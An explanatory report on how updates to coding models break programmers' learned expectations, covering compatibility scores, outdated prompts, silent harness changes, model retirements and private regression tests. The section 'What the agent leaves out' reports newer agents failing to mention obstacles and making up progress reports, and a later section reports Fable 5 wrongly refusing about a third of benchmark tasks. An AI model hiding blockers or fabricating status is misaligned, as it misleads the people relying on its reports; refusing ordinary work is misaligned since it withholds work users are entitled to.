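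METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that the staff knew about the first trial and corrected their guesses for it, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less suited to their work.

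## Why can a better model break a programmer's expectations?

A programmer's knowledge of an assistant comes from using a particular model version. The next version may be better overall and still fail at something the old one did reliably. If the programmer has stopped checking that kind of work, they can miss more mistakes with the better model than with the old one.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, before today's coding assistants existed, that a more accurate model can break its user's expectations. They imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.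 The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its advice about them even when it is wrong.

### A more accurate model and a worse team

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game. Paid online workers labeled objects as defective or not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to sort the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin failed, such as on every blue square.

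Marvin started out right 80% of the time. At that rate, a worker who accepted every answer would break even, while one who knew exactly which objects Marvin got wrong would earn 320 cents per 100 objects. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a Marvin that failed on fewer of the same objects, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and they did better than before. Others got a Marvin that failed on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%.

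Suppose all of Marvin's failures after the update fall on objects where a worker has learned to trust its answers. Out of every 100 objects, she accepts Marvin's answer on 80. Of those answers, 65 are right and 15 are wrong, so she earns 20 cents instead of 320.

Workers recovered part of the loss as they gradually learned the new failures, and their results levelled off again. But they found out after every object in the game whether they had been right. A programmer often finds out much later, and by then the vendor may have released another version.

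### Counting what an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't is called a regression, and each regression lowers the score.

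Suppose a programmer gives an agent 100 tasks a month. The old version gets 80 right, and she has learned which 20 it gets wrong, so she reviews only those. The new version gets 90 right, including all 20 that the old version failed, but it fails 10 of the 80 that the old version got right. The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent gets wrong | 20 | 10 |
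| Errors in the 20 tasks she reviews | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in the 80 tasks she doesn't review | 0 | 10 |

The agent makes half as many errors, but the number that get past her rises from 0 to 10. The 20 tasks she still checks are all correct, so her reviewing catches nothing. She may not notice for a while, because if she checks a random five of the 80 tasks she normally trusts, there is about an even chance that all five are correct.

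Another update could also get 90 tasks right by keeping the original 80 and fixing 10 of the others. Its compatibility score would be 1, and she would miss no errors. A benchmark that counts correct answers would give the two updates the same score.

The score counts every regression, but regressions harm a programmer only in work she doesn't check. If the 10 new failures were all in database migrations, which she reviews anyway because mistakes there can do so much damage, the update wouldn't harm her. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update *locally* compatible if it keeps every correct answer that a particular user trusts, and *globally* compatible if it keeps every correct answer. A vendor with a million users can hardly track what each of them trusts, so it can realistically aim only for global compatibility.

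A new version can't have more regressions than failures. If it gets 90 of 100 tasks right, it can have at most 10 regressions, and if it gets 99 right, it can have at most one. So on a fixed set of tasks, the problem should shrink as models get close to solving all of them. But programmers tend to give better agents longer and harder jobs, and then have to learn where the agents fail on those.

### Why training doesn't protect old successes

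Ordinary training does nothing to prevent regressions. Bansal and colleagues studied classifiers, which choose between a few possible answers, for example to predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. A developer trains a classifier by minimising its loss, a number that falls as the classifier gives the right answer a higher probability. The usual loss depends only on the right answer and the new classifier's probabilities, so a mistake adds the same amount to the loss whether or not the old version got that case right.

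Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors, which they call dissonance:

new loss = usual loss + λ × dissonance

The dissonance equals the usual loss on cases the old version got right and zero on cases it got wrong. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to dissonance in the total loss. Suppose λ is 2 and the new classifier gives the right answer a probability of 60%. The usual loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The total loss is also 0.51 if the old version got the case wrong, but it triples to 1.53 if the old version got it right. Training therefore puts more weight on preserving the old version's correct answers.

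They also tried penalising the new classifier when its probabilities differed from the old one's. This pushes it to copy the old one's mistakes too, so in a third variant they applied the penalty only where the old one was right.

Bansal and colleagues measured how large the problem was without any penalty. They trained classifiers first on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would default. The retrained classifiers were all better at ranking cases from low risk to high, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest scores may partly reflect a fall in accuracy, because a classifier can rank cases better and still get fewer of them right. The penalty could make an update noticeably more compatible with little loss of performance, but making it almost completely compatible reduced performance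 substantially.

This method is harder to apply to coding models, because a function has many correct versions and nobody has a list of everything that programmers rely on a model to do. Only the model's developer can apply the penalty, so programmers who measure a regression can't train the model to remove it.

### When better instruction-following breaks old prompts

Programmers also have rules for wording requests, and these can stop working after an update because the new model follows instructions better. Anthropic's developer guides are a useful record of this, since the company revises its advice with each release.

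In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. For example, it suggested expanding the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features as possible and an instruction to go beyond the basics. A programmer who gave the new model only the short prompt would probably have got a plainer dashboard than before, and could easily have decided that the new model was lazy.

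The advice later reversed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic told users "Say it once", because earlier models had sometimes needed repeated instructions and this one didn't. Developers had also got used to writing instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" to make a model use a tool at all. Anthropic warns that the same words can make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often, and that a plain "Use this tool when..." works better. It also advises cutting back instructions to be thorough, because the 4.6 models can take them too far.

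When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results. The earlier models had "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", whereas Opus 4.7 takes them literally. For example, an instruction file might have contained the line "ask before changing any file" for a year. If the old model ignored the line for small edits, the programmer may have forgotten it was there. When the new model follows it and stops to ask about every typo, it seems to the programmer to have become timid.

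Old instructions can also make a model's work worse. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, skills (saved instructions for a particular kind of task) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Prompts that tell the model to explain its reasoning in its reply can cause another problem. Many people added such lines because they improved older models' answers, but on Fable 5 they can trigger a refusal, after which the request may go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A programmer who switches to Fable 5 could therefore get answers from Opus 4.8 because of one old sentence in a prompt.

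### One instruction in several versions

Anthropic's guidance on the instruction "Before you finish, check your work" depends on the model, even though the advice sounds timeless.

| Model | Anthropic's guidance |
|---|---|
| Current Claude models in general | Include the instruction. It catches errors reliably, especially in code and mathematics. |
| Opus 5 | Remove it. The model already checks its work well, and the instruction makes it check too much. |
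| Fable 5 | On long jobs, ask for checks at regular intervals, preferably by separate agents with a fresh context. |
| Fable 5.2 | At higher effort settings, the model may start agents to review its work without an instruction to do so. |

A programmer who brought this line to Opus 5 in an instruction file would get slower, more expensive work. If she deleted it and then gave Fable 5 an overnight job, she should put it back. With Fable 5.2, she might then want to check whether she was paying for the same review twice.

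Even neighbouring versions of a model can respond differently to the same instruction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the example of telling the model to answer directly without deliberating. Fable 5.1 usually does so, but in Anthropic's tests Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above, and Anthropic now recommends lowering the effort setting instead. This can cause a confusing failure in programs that limit the length of each response. Thinking counts towards the limit, so a request that worked on Fable 5.1 may reach it on Fable 5.2 before any of the answer appears.

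Anthropic trained these models and can test them more thoroughly than its customers, so its guides are good evidence that advice about wording goes out of date. They are weaker evidence of how much this matters, because they rarely give figures. Anthropic asks developers to assume that any technique that names a model was measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

### What the agent leaves out

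Programmers also learn how far they can rely on an agent's reports, and an update can change how reliable those reports are. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception".

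Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add up sales from three regional files, one of which is missing. After months with GPT-6 Astra, he may have learned that the agent usually mentions such problems, so he assumes that a report that mentions no problems means all three files were there. With GPT-6.2, that conclusion is less safe. He also watches the agent for improper actions slightly more closely than he now needs to. The new models scored about the same as the old one on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so an average of the results could have hidden both changes.

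OpenAI has added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, so the same model may report obstacles more reliably in Codex than in another company's harness. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5 to check every claim of progress against the results of its actions nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. An agent's honesty, like its willingness to ask questions, can therefore depend on its instructions as well as on the model.

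### What happened to Tursio's prompts

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that prompts refined for one model failed some tests on newer ones. Their company, Tursio, makes a search application that turns plain English questions into database queries. They had refined its prompts for GPT-4-32k until the prompts passed every test. OpenAI was retiring that model, so they tried the same prompts on two newer ones. The prompts passed 98% of the tests with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview.

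Because the old model had passed every test, these pass rates are also compatibility scores, of 0.98 and 0.973. The comparison favors the old model because Tursio had tuned its prompts to it. The old model's perfect score also means the tests can't show what the newer models might have done better.

Many of the failures involved things the prompts hadn't specified. For questions about how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort the results, which the prompt hadn't explicitly required. Both newer models misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a time. GPT-4.5-preview also added messages such as "could not find", which a person might find helpful but Tursio's software couldn't process.

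Tripathi and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning, in its guide to GPT-4.1, that the model follows instructions more closely and infers less of what they imply. So they rewrote Tursio's prompts. The original prompt for finding a query's filters was a few short sentences followed by examples. The new one set out the exact output format and told the model to infer any columns that the question only implied. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The model had already been capable of the work, but the old prompts had relied on the older model's guesses.

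A programmer in a chat window would have noticed most of these failures and rephrased the request. An instruction file is more like Tursio's prompts, because people often write it once and never look at it again.

### Do prompting techniques for code age?

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested whether well-known prompting techniques keep working when the model changes, using three pairs of older and newer models. Each model generated code for 195 Python functions three times with each technique. The table gives the average number of functions that passed their tests.

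| Model | Plain request | Two examples added | "Step by step" added | Step by step, with right and wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 85 | 81 | 90 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Mistral-Large | 79 | 89 | 76 | 89 |

Someone who had learned to include two examples in their requests would have lost five functions by moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, while someone who typed plain requests would have gained one. Including the examples had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's results by about 10%, but it raised GPT-4o's by only about 3%.

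A newer model can benefit more from examples than an older one. Examples made Qwen2 worse and Qwen2.5 slightly better, and adding wrong examples as well helped Qwen2.5 more. Asking for step-by-step thinking helped the older Mistral model, which has 7 billion parameters, and hurt the newer one, which has 123 billion, so either age or size may explain the difference.

These differences are small, and Rudyk and colleagues report only descriptive statistics. In their study, GPT-4o solved 43.6% of the 195 tasks when given examples, compared with 51.6% of the same tasks in the earlier study they were partly repeating. That gap of eight percentage points is about three times as large as the five-function loss. If two studies of GPT-4o can differ by that much, a loss of five functions may not mean much. All six models are also well behind current ones, so the table is a poor guide to choosing a technique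 today. It is better evidence that a technique's value depends on the model and can rise or fall with an update.

### Regressions hidden by a rising average

Totals like these can't show how many individual cases changed from right to wrong. That requires comparing two versions case by case. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, did this for a different task, in which a model grades how relevant a passage is to a search query. Grades run from 0 to 3, and a grade is right only if it exactly matches a human assessor's. Yu and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only the model. The accuracy ranges below cover two sets of queries.

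| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Judgments that went from right to wrong | Compatibility score (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 58–59% | 43–49% | 22.6% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23–24% | 36–41% | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 47–59% | 54–62% | 5.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 45–52% | 47–51% | 2.3% | 0.95 |

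Yu and colleagues describe the percentages of lost judgments as shares of the judgments the old model got right, but their accuracy figures only make sense if these are shares of *all* judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgments would have lowered its accuracy by 16 points, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was at least 20 points lower. The compatibility scores in the table therefore treat the losses as shares of all judgments, which makes the regressions more serious than the paper's wording suggests.

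The two updates at the top of the table made the model worse at this task with this prompt. The Llama update is closer to the doctor's situation. Accuracy rose by more than half, but the new version was wrong on more than a quarter of the judgments that the old one had got right. Going back to Llama 3 would not have solved the problem, because on 21.8% of all judgments Llama 3.1 was right and Llama 3 was wrong.

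More detailed instructions don't reliably prevent regressions. Yu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, in which the model rates how well the passage answers a list of questions. With this prompt, switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash turned 11.5% of judgments from right to wrong, compared with 4.8% for the simpler prompt. But for the switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the elaborate prompt reduced that share from 28.0% to 11.5%.

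The researchers also looked at why newer Gemini Flash models made errors that older ones hadn't. With the simpler prompt, the largest category (31%) was giving too much weight to one word or requirement, and another 14% came from applying the criteria too strictly. Anthropic warned of a similar problem with Opus 4.7, that bad wording does more harm when a model follows its instructions more closely. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted the errors into these categories, and the researchers checked only 50 of its decisions by hand.

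Code would probably show fewer regressions than these figures suggest, because assessors often disagree about whether a passage deserves a 2 or a 3, whereas a function usually either passes its tests or fails them. Some judgments may also change from one run to the next without any update. Yu and colleagues repeated some runs and got almost identical accuracy, but individual judgments can change even when the overall accuracy stays the same. The figures show that a model with a better average can still get wrong what it previously got right, but they can't be used to predict how many of a programmer's own tasks a current coding agent will get wrong after its next update.

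### Why the comparison with a junior engineer hides this

A junior engineer who improves rarely loses an old skill suddenly. If she could write a file parser in March and learns to design databases in April, she can still write the parser in May. People's skills usually fade slowly, and from lack of use. So a manager can sensibly check less as a junior improves, without rechecking the kinds of tasks the junior has done well for months.

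An updated coding agent has its own weights and replaces the old version all at once, much as if a better-qualified stranger had taken over a junior engineer's job. But a programmer who thinks of the agent as a junior engineer is likely to treat the update as the same junior gaining experience. A manager wouldn't assume that the stranger was good at exactly the same things as the junior. The programmer has less reason to wonder, because the product has the same name and window as before. Saved notes add to the impression that nothing has changed, since they carry over all the corrections the programmer gave the old version.

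Anthropic's comparison with a brilliant new employee works better when the model changes, provided that the programmer treats each new version as another new employee. People seem to do this to some extent when they know they have switched, as the users who tried GPT-4 did in Zhu and colleagues' chatbot logs. But vendors sometimes change a product without announcing it.

Thinking of the agent as software also helps, because programmers know that a new version of a library can break their code, and careful ones run their tests before adopting it. Bansal and colleagues borrowed the idea of compatibility from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The comparison with a library is imperfect, because a library's developers can usually list what they changed. A company that releases a model can describe its general tendencies, as Anthropic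 does, but can't list every task at which the model has become worse.

The comparison with a junior can also make programmers slow to notice sudden gains. They wouldn't expect a junior who couldn't redesign the payment system last week to manage it this week, so they may not retry the task with a new model version, even though it might now succeed. Anthropic advises teams to start Fable 5 on harder tasks than they would have given earlier models, because people who try it only on simple work tend to underestimate what it can do.

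## What do programmers do when the model changes, and what helps?

When a company retires a model, software that requests it by name stops working until someone edits the code. Many projects keep a public record of their edits, so researchers can see what developers did and when. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used these records to study thousands of moves away from retired models.

The study covers applications built on models, such as a website that sends its customers' questions to Claude. It is only indirect evidence about people who use coding assistants, because a vendor can switch an assistant's model without users having to edit anything. But application developers and assistant users both have to decide whether to check the new model or assume it will behave like the old one.

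### Moving off a retired model

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved sets of changes to a project) whose messages mentioned a retired model or service along with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026. Kim compared these with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published, and kept those whose messages named a retired model and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". After Kim discarded commits that moved *to* the named model, 5,139 remained, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down.

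Keyword searches can return false matches, so two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They judged only 62% to be real moves away from a retired model, and false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after them. Correcting for this raised the share of moves made after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (confidence interval 79% to 84%).

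Of the real moves after shutdown, 40% were repairs to a live product, 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no failure, and 14% were tidying. So about a third of all moves, not four in five, were clearly emergency repairs, though some developers may have fixed a failure without mentioning it. Other failures were hard to notice. For example, one application hid the error from its retired model and identified every animal as a golden retriever.

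Developers tended to move earlier when they had more notice. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by roughly 60%. The shares below are uncorrected.

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
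| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Much of the pattern comes from the last row. The Assistants API was a service, not a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have pushed teams to plan ahead. The pattern is weak among the other rows, where six months' notice for the GPT-4 vision preview did no better than two months' for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

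Few projects recorded any check on the new model. Only 8% of the matched commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite (tests for things that used to work). The true rate of testing is probably higher, because developers can run tests without mentioning them, and 11% of commits added a line of testing code. Still, a typical commit added only 14 lines. Developers who change only the model's name can miss problems like Tursio's, where some prompts failed on newer models.

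Going through one model retirement didn't seem to prepare projects for the next. Among the 85 projects Kim found that had been through at least two, 73% of moves were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards. Projects did make repairs faster, with the median delay falling from 45 days to 22. Some developers learned of a retirement only from an error message, and Kim points out that an email warning may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. A named owner for each agent would help here too, if the warnings reached that person.

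### Changes under the same name

A model's retirement has a date, but other changes reach programmers without a new model name. Sometimes the vendor doesn't know about them either.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made its answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then became more common after a routine change on August 29, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong machine. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same machine, so one programmer could keep getting worse answers while a colleague noticed no change.

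Another fault occasionally made the wrong tokens very probable, which put Thai characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The last was a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration. This depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and then fail.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first complaints also looked like those any product gets. According to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on September 12 that it had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

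The next wave of complaints was about Claude Code, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the product around the model:

| Dates (2026) | Change | What programmers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
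| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| April 16 to 20 | Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short | Worse code |

Anthropic had explained the effort change in a message inside the product, but most people kept the new default and some still felt that Claude had got worse. The bug shows how a person-like explanation can mislead. Claude seemed forgetful to programmers, and the natural response to a forgetful colleague is to repeat the instruction or ask for more care. Neither would have brought back the deleted text, but starting a new session would have worked, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle.

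### Were the complaints right?

In both cases, many users were right that something had got worse, though they had no way to know what. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these products closely, concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems" but that the models had not caused them.

The evidence on OpenAI's Codex is more mixed. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, described how the Codex team investigated complaints that the agent had declined since September. A group of engineers spent a week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. They found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests of two months of prompt changes showed no decline.

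How people were using Codex was part of the explanation. More sessions were outgrowing the context window and continuing from a summary, and the team's tests confirmed that results get worse with each summary. People were also connecting more external tools. So a programmer could be right that Codex was doing worse on their work even if OpenAI hadn't made the model worse. Both companies were investigating their own products and had reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but Anthropic admitted faults in its two reports that outsiders would have struggled to prove.

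A sudden change in a test result can also mislead. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, ran the same test with GPT-4o in May and June 2026 and got opposite results. An agent repeatedly chose one of 11 answering styles, GPT-4o judged whether the answer beat a standard one, and the agent then used the winning styles more often. Liu measured how far the preferences the agent learned on one kind of task carried over to another, where zero means not at all and anything above 0.5 counts as strong. The eight runs in May averaged 1.18 in one direction and 1.09 in the other, while all eight in June gave zero.

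Liu had requested the same dated version of GPT-4o both times and considers a silent update by OpenAI the only plausible explanation, but there are others. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party service, which could have changed its settings or passed the requests to a different model. The June test may also have failed. The agent chooses styles partly at random, so two sets of learned preferences should almost never match exactly, yet in June they matched every time. That would happen if the program couldn't read GPT-4o's verdicts and the agent never learned anything. When Liu ran the test through another service on June 27, the strong effect was back. If OpenAI did change the model, it must have reversed the change within weeks or made it for only some customers.

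Some symptoms are good evidence on their own that a model has got worse. Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, for example, don't come from a badly worded prompt. A feeling that the agent has become lazy is much weaker evidence, but a programmer can often test it by counting something the agent does. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before changing it towards editing first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but the symptoms it describes largely match hers. Logs like these can show that behaviour changed and roughly when, but not why, since the person's tasks may have changed over the same weeks.

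Most people try something quicker. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user raised the effort setting to the maximum and was still disappointed, while another went back to GPT-5.4 and found it "working fine for now". Switching back is a sensible experiment, but people usually do it after a run of bad luck, so the next few tasks would probably have gone better anyway.

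### A private test set

A more reliable method is to run the same small set of tasks on each version. The tasks should come from the programmer's own work and have results that a program can check. Most should be tasks that the current version gets right, especially ones the programmer no longer reviews. Each run starts from the same project state, with the same instruction file, tools and effort setting. It is best to run the set on the old version before it disappears, so that there are results to compare with.

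*Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026) describes a set of about this size, with ten tasks that are each run three times on Fable 5 and on Opus 4.8 and marked by code. 3h4x wrote the set because both models in an earlier comparison had scored 30 out of 30, so the comparison couldn't show which was better. A set on which a model already gets full marks can still show whether an update has made the model worse, though not whether it has improved.

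The results below are invented. They show ten tasks on an old and a new version of the model, first with one run and then with five, including the first.

| Task | What the program checks | Old, first run | New, first run | Old, passes in 5 | New, passes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read dates in three formats | Hidden tests pass | Pass | Pass | 5 | 5 |
| Add a database column | Change applies and reverses | Pass | Pass | 4 | 5 |
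| Fix a time-zone bug | Failing test now passes | Fail | Pass | 2 | 3 |
| Rename a function everywhere | Old name is gone, tests pass | Pass | Pass | 5 | 5 |
| Install a package | Agent ran pnpm, not npm | Pass | Pass | 5 | 5 |
| Reject bad email addresses | 20 sample addresses | Pass | Fail | 4 | 4 |
| Add up three sales files, one missing | Report names the missing file | Pass | Fail | 5 | 0 |
| Speed up a slow query | Same rows, under one second | Fail | Fail | 1 | 3 |
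| Delete unused code | Tests pass, protected files unchanged | Pass | Pass | 4 | 4 |
| Build a password-reset page | Page uses the new login module | Pass | Pass | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **8 of 10** | **7 of 10** | **40 of 50** | **39 of 50** |

After one run, the new version looks slightly worse, by eight to seven, but this is almost no evidence of a real difference. The versions differed on three tasks, with the old version doing better on two and the new version on one. If they were equally good at each task, the old version would still win at least two of those three half the time. Convincing evidence would require about six differences, all favouring the same version, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

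### Separating chance from change

Over repeated runs, the email task, which seemed to have got worse, passes four times out of five on both versions, so its earlier failure was probably bad luck. The slow query seems to have improved from one pass to three, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time.

The missing sales file is different because the old version mentioned it in all five runs and the new one in none. If the versions behaved alike, five passes in ten runs would all come from the same version only once in 126 times. A programmer comparing ten tasks has ten chances to see such a coincidence, so it would be wise to run this task another five times on each version. If the result holds, she should start checking for missing files herself or add an instruction to report them. The totals of 40 and 39 hide this change, just as an average hides changes that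 a compatibility score shows.

It also helps to run the test set twice on the old version before the update arrives. The difference between the two results gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

A perfect score can give false confidence too. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran two small tests on one model at low, medium and high effort, three times each. All 18 runs got full marks, and the only difference Saxton found was time, with high effort taking about 50% longer than low on the coding test. If the runs were independent, 18 passes would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. Saxton likewise says that the runs show what can happen but don't measure a rate, and that they provide no evidence about long, hard work.

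When results on a task get worse, the way it fails can suggest what to change. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* recommends a higher effort setting if Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway. If Claude had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, Anthropic recommends a more capable model. A programmer can test this advice by rerunning only the failed tasks with one setting changed.

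### What pinning can and can't hold still

Pinning means requesting a model version by its exact name, which often includes a date, so that the vendor's next release doesn't replace it automatically. This gives a team time to run its test set and choose when to switch, but other things that affect the output can still change.

Pinning works only until the vendor shuts the hosted model down, after which nobody can keep using it as they could an old copy of a software library. Programmers who pin a model without watching for its retirement date can therefore face a sudden failure, although Kim's coders found this in only 6 of 118 real moves.

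One name may also cover more than one model. In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 causes a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. It misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the answer, so a programmer who read only the answer would have credited the work to Fable 5.

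Pinning the model doesn't keep the harness from changing either. All three of Claude Code's problems in 2026 arose under unchanged model names, and developers who called the same models directly were unaffected. A useful test record therefore includes the coding assistant's version, the effort setting and the instruction file as well as the model's name. Even a record this detailed wouldn't have caught the faults of 2025, when the same request could go to either a working machine or a faulty one.

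### Pruning old instructions

Anthropic's version-specific guides show that instructions that helped one model can make the next one perform worse. Few people want to delete a line that once fixed a problem, so instruction files tend to grow.

A line such as "we use pnpm here" is worth keeping because it states a fact about the project that no model could reliably guess. Someone probably added "think very carefully and check everything twice" to correct an older model's habit, so that line is a better candidate for removal. The programmer can delete a few such lines, rerun the test set and restore any that matter. This is easier if each line has a note of the model and the mistake that prompted it. Anthropic has added a similar rule to its instruction file, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model.

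Anthropic used a more thorough version of this method to investigate Claude Code. The instruction it added in April was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final replies to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems with it. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

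A programmer testing on ten tasks couldn't have found that. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 attempts with the line and another 3,000 without it. With a small test set, a programmer can learn that a deleted line was essential, but not that a remaining line makes everything slightly worse. When the tests are inconclusive, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter file. The Codex team reached a similar view from its own tests, and recommends simple setups and short, focused conversations.

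### Reading the change notes

Programmers can use vendors' notes to decide what to test. The previous section's example of unreported obstacles came from OpenAI's release announcement, and the missing sales file tests directly for that problem.

Changes to the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, are harder to follow. Anthropic publishes current and past versions of these prompts for its Claude apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, turned them into a history that shows which words changed. Some prompts changed without a new model version, as Haiku 4.5's did in January 2026 and Opus 4's did twice. The prompt for Fable 5.1 has a new instruction to keep answers brief and give only a high-level summary unless someone asks for detail. A person who got less detailed answers from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5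 might attribute the difference to the model, when that instruction could be the cause.

The history has a large gap for programmers because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt in this way. Even the apps' published prompts are incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, it described rules from other, unpublished blocks of instructions. Vendors also can't announce faults they haven't found. Change notes are a good source of ideas for tests, but a missing note is weak evidence that nothing changed.

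### A new version as a new character

Anthropic also advises people who miss an old model. Its *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* presents the change of version as a change of character. It acknowledges that some people value a particular model "on a personal level" and suggests ways to make its successor feel familiar. Users can turn on memory, describe the style they like, or ask Claude to read their favourite past conversations and write instructions for itself. Anthropic describes this as giving feedback to the new model, although it only adds to the model's context.

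The page is for all Claude users, but some of its advice is useful to programmers. Anthropic recommends trying newer models as soon as it announces a retirement, and comparing them side by side on the prompts that matter most. Those prompts serve as an informal private test set, which could have helped Kim's late movers. Thinking of the new model as a new character may also help people accept that they have to relearn how it behaves.

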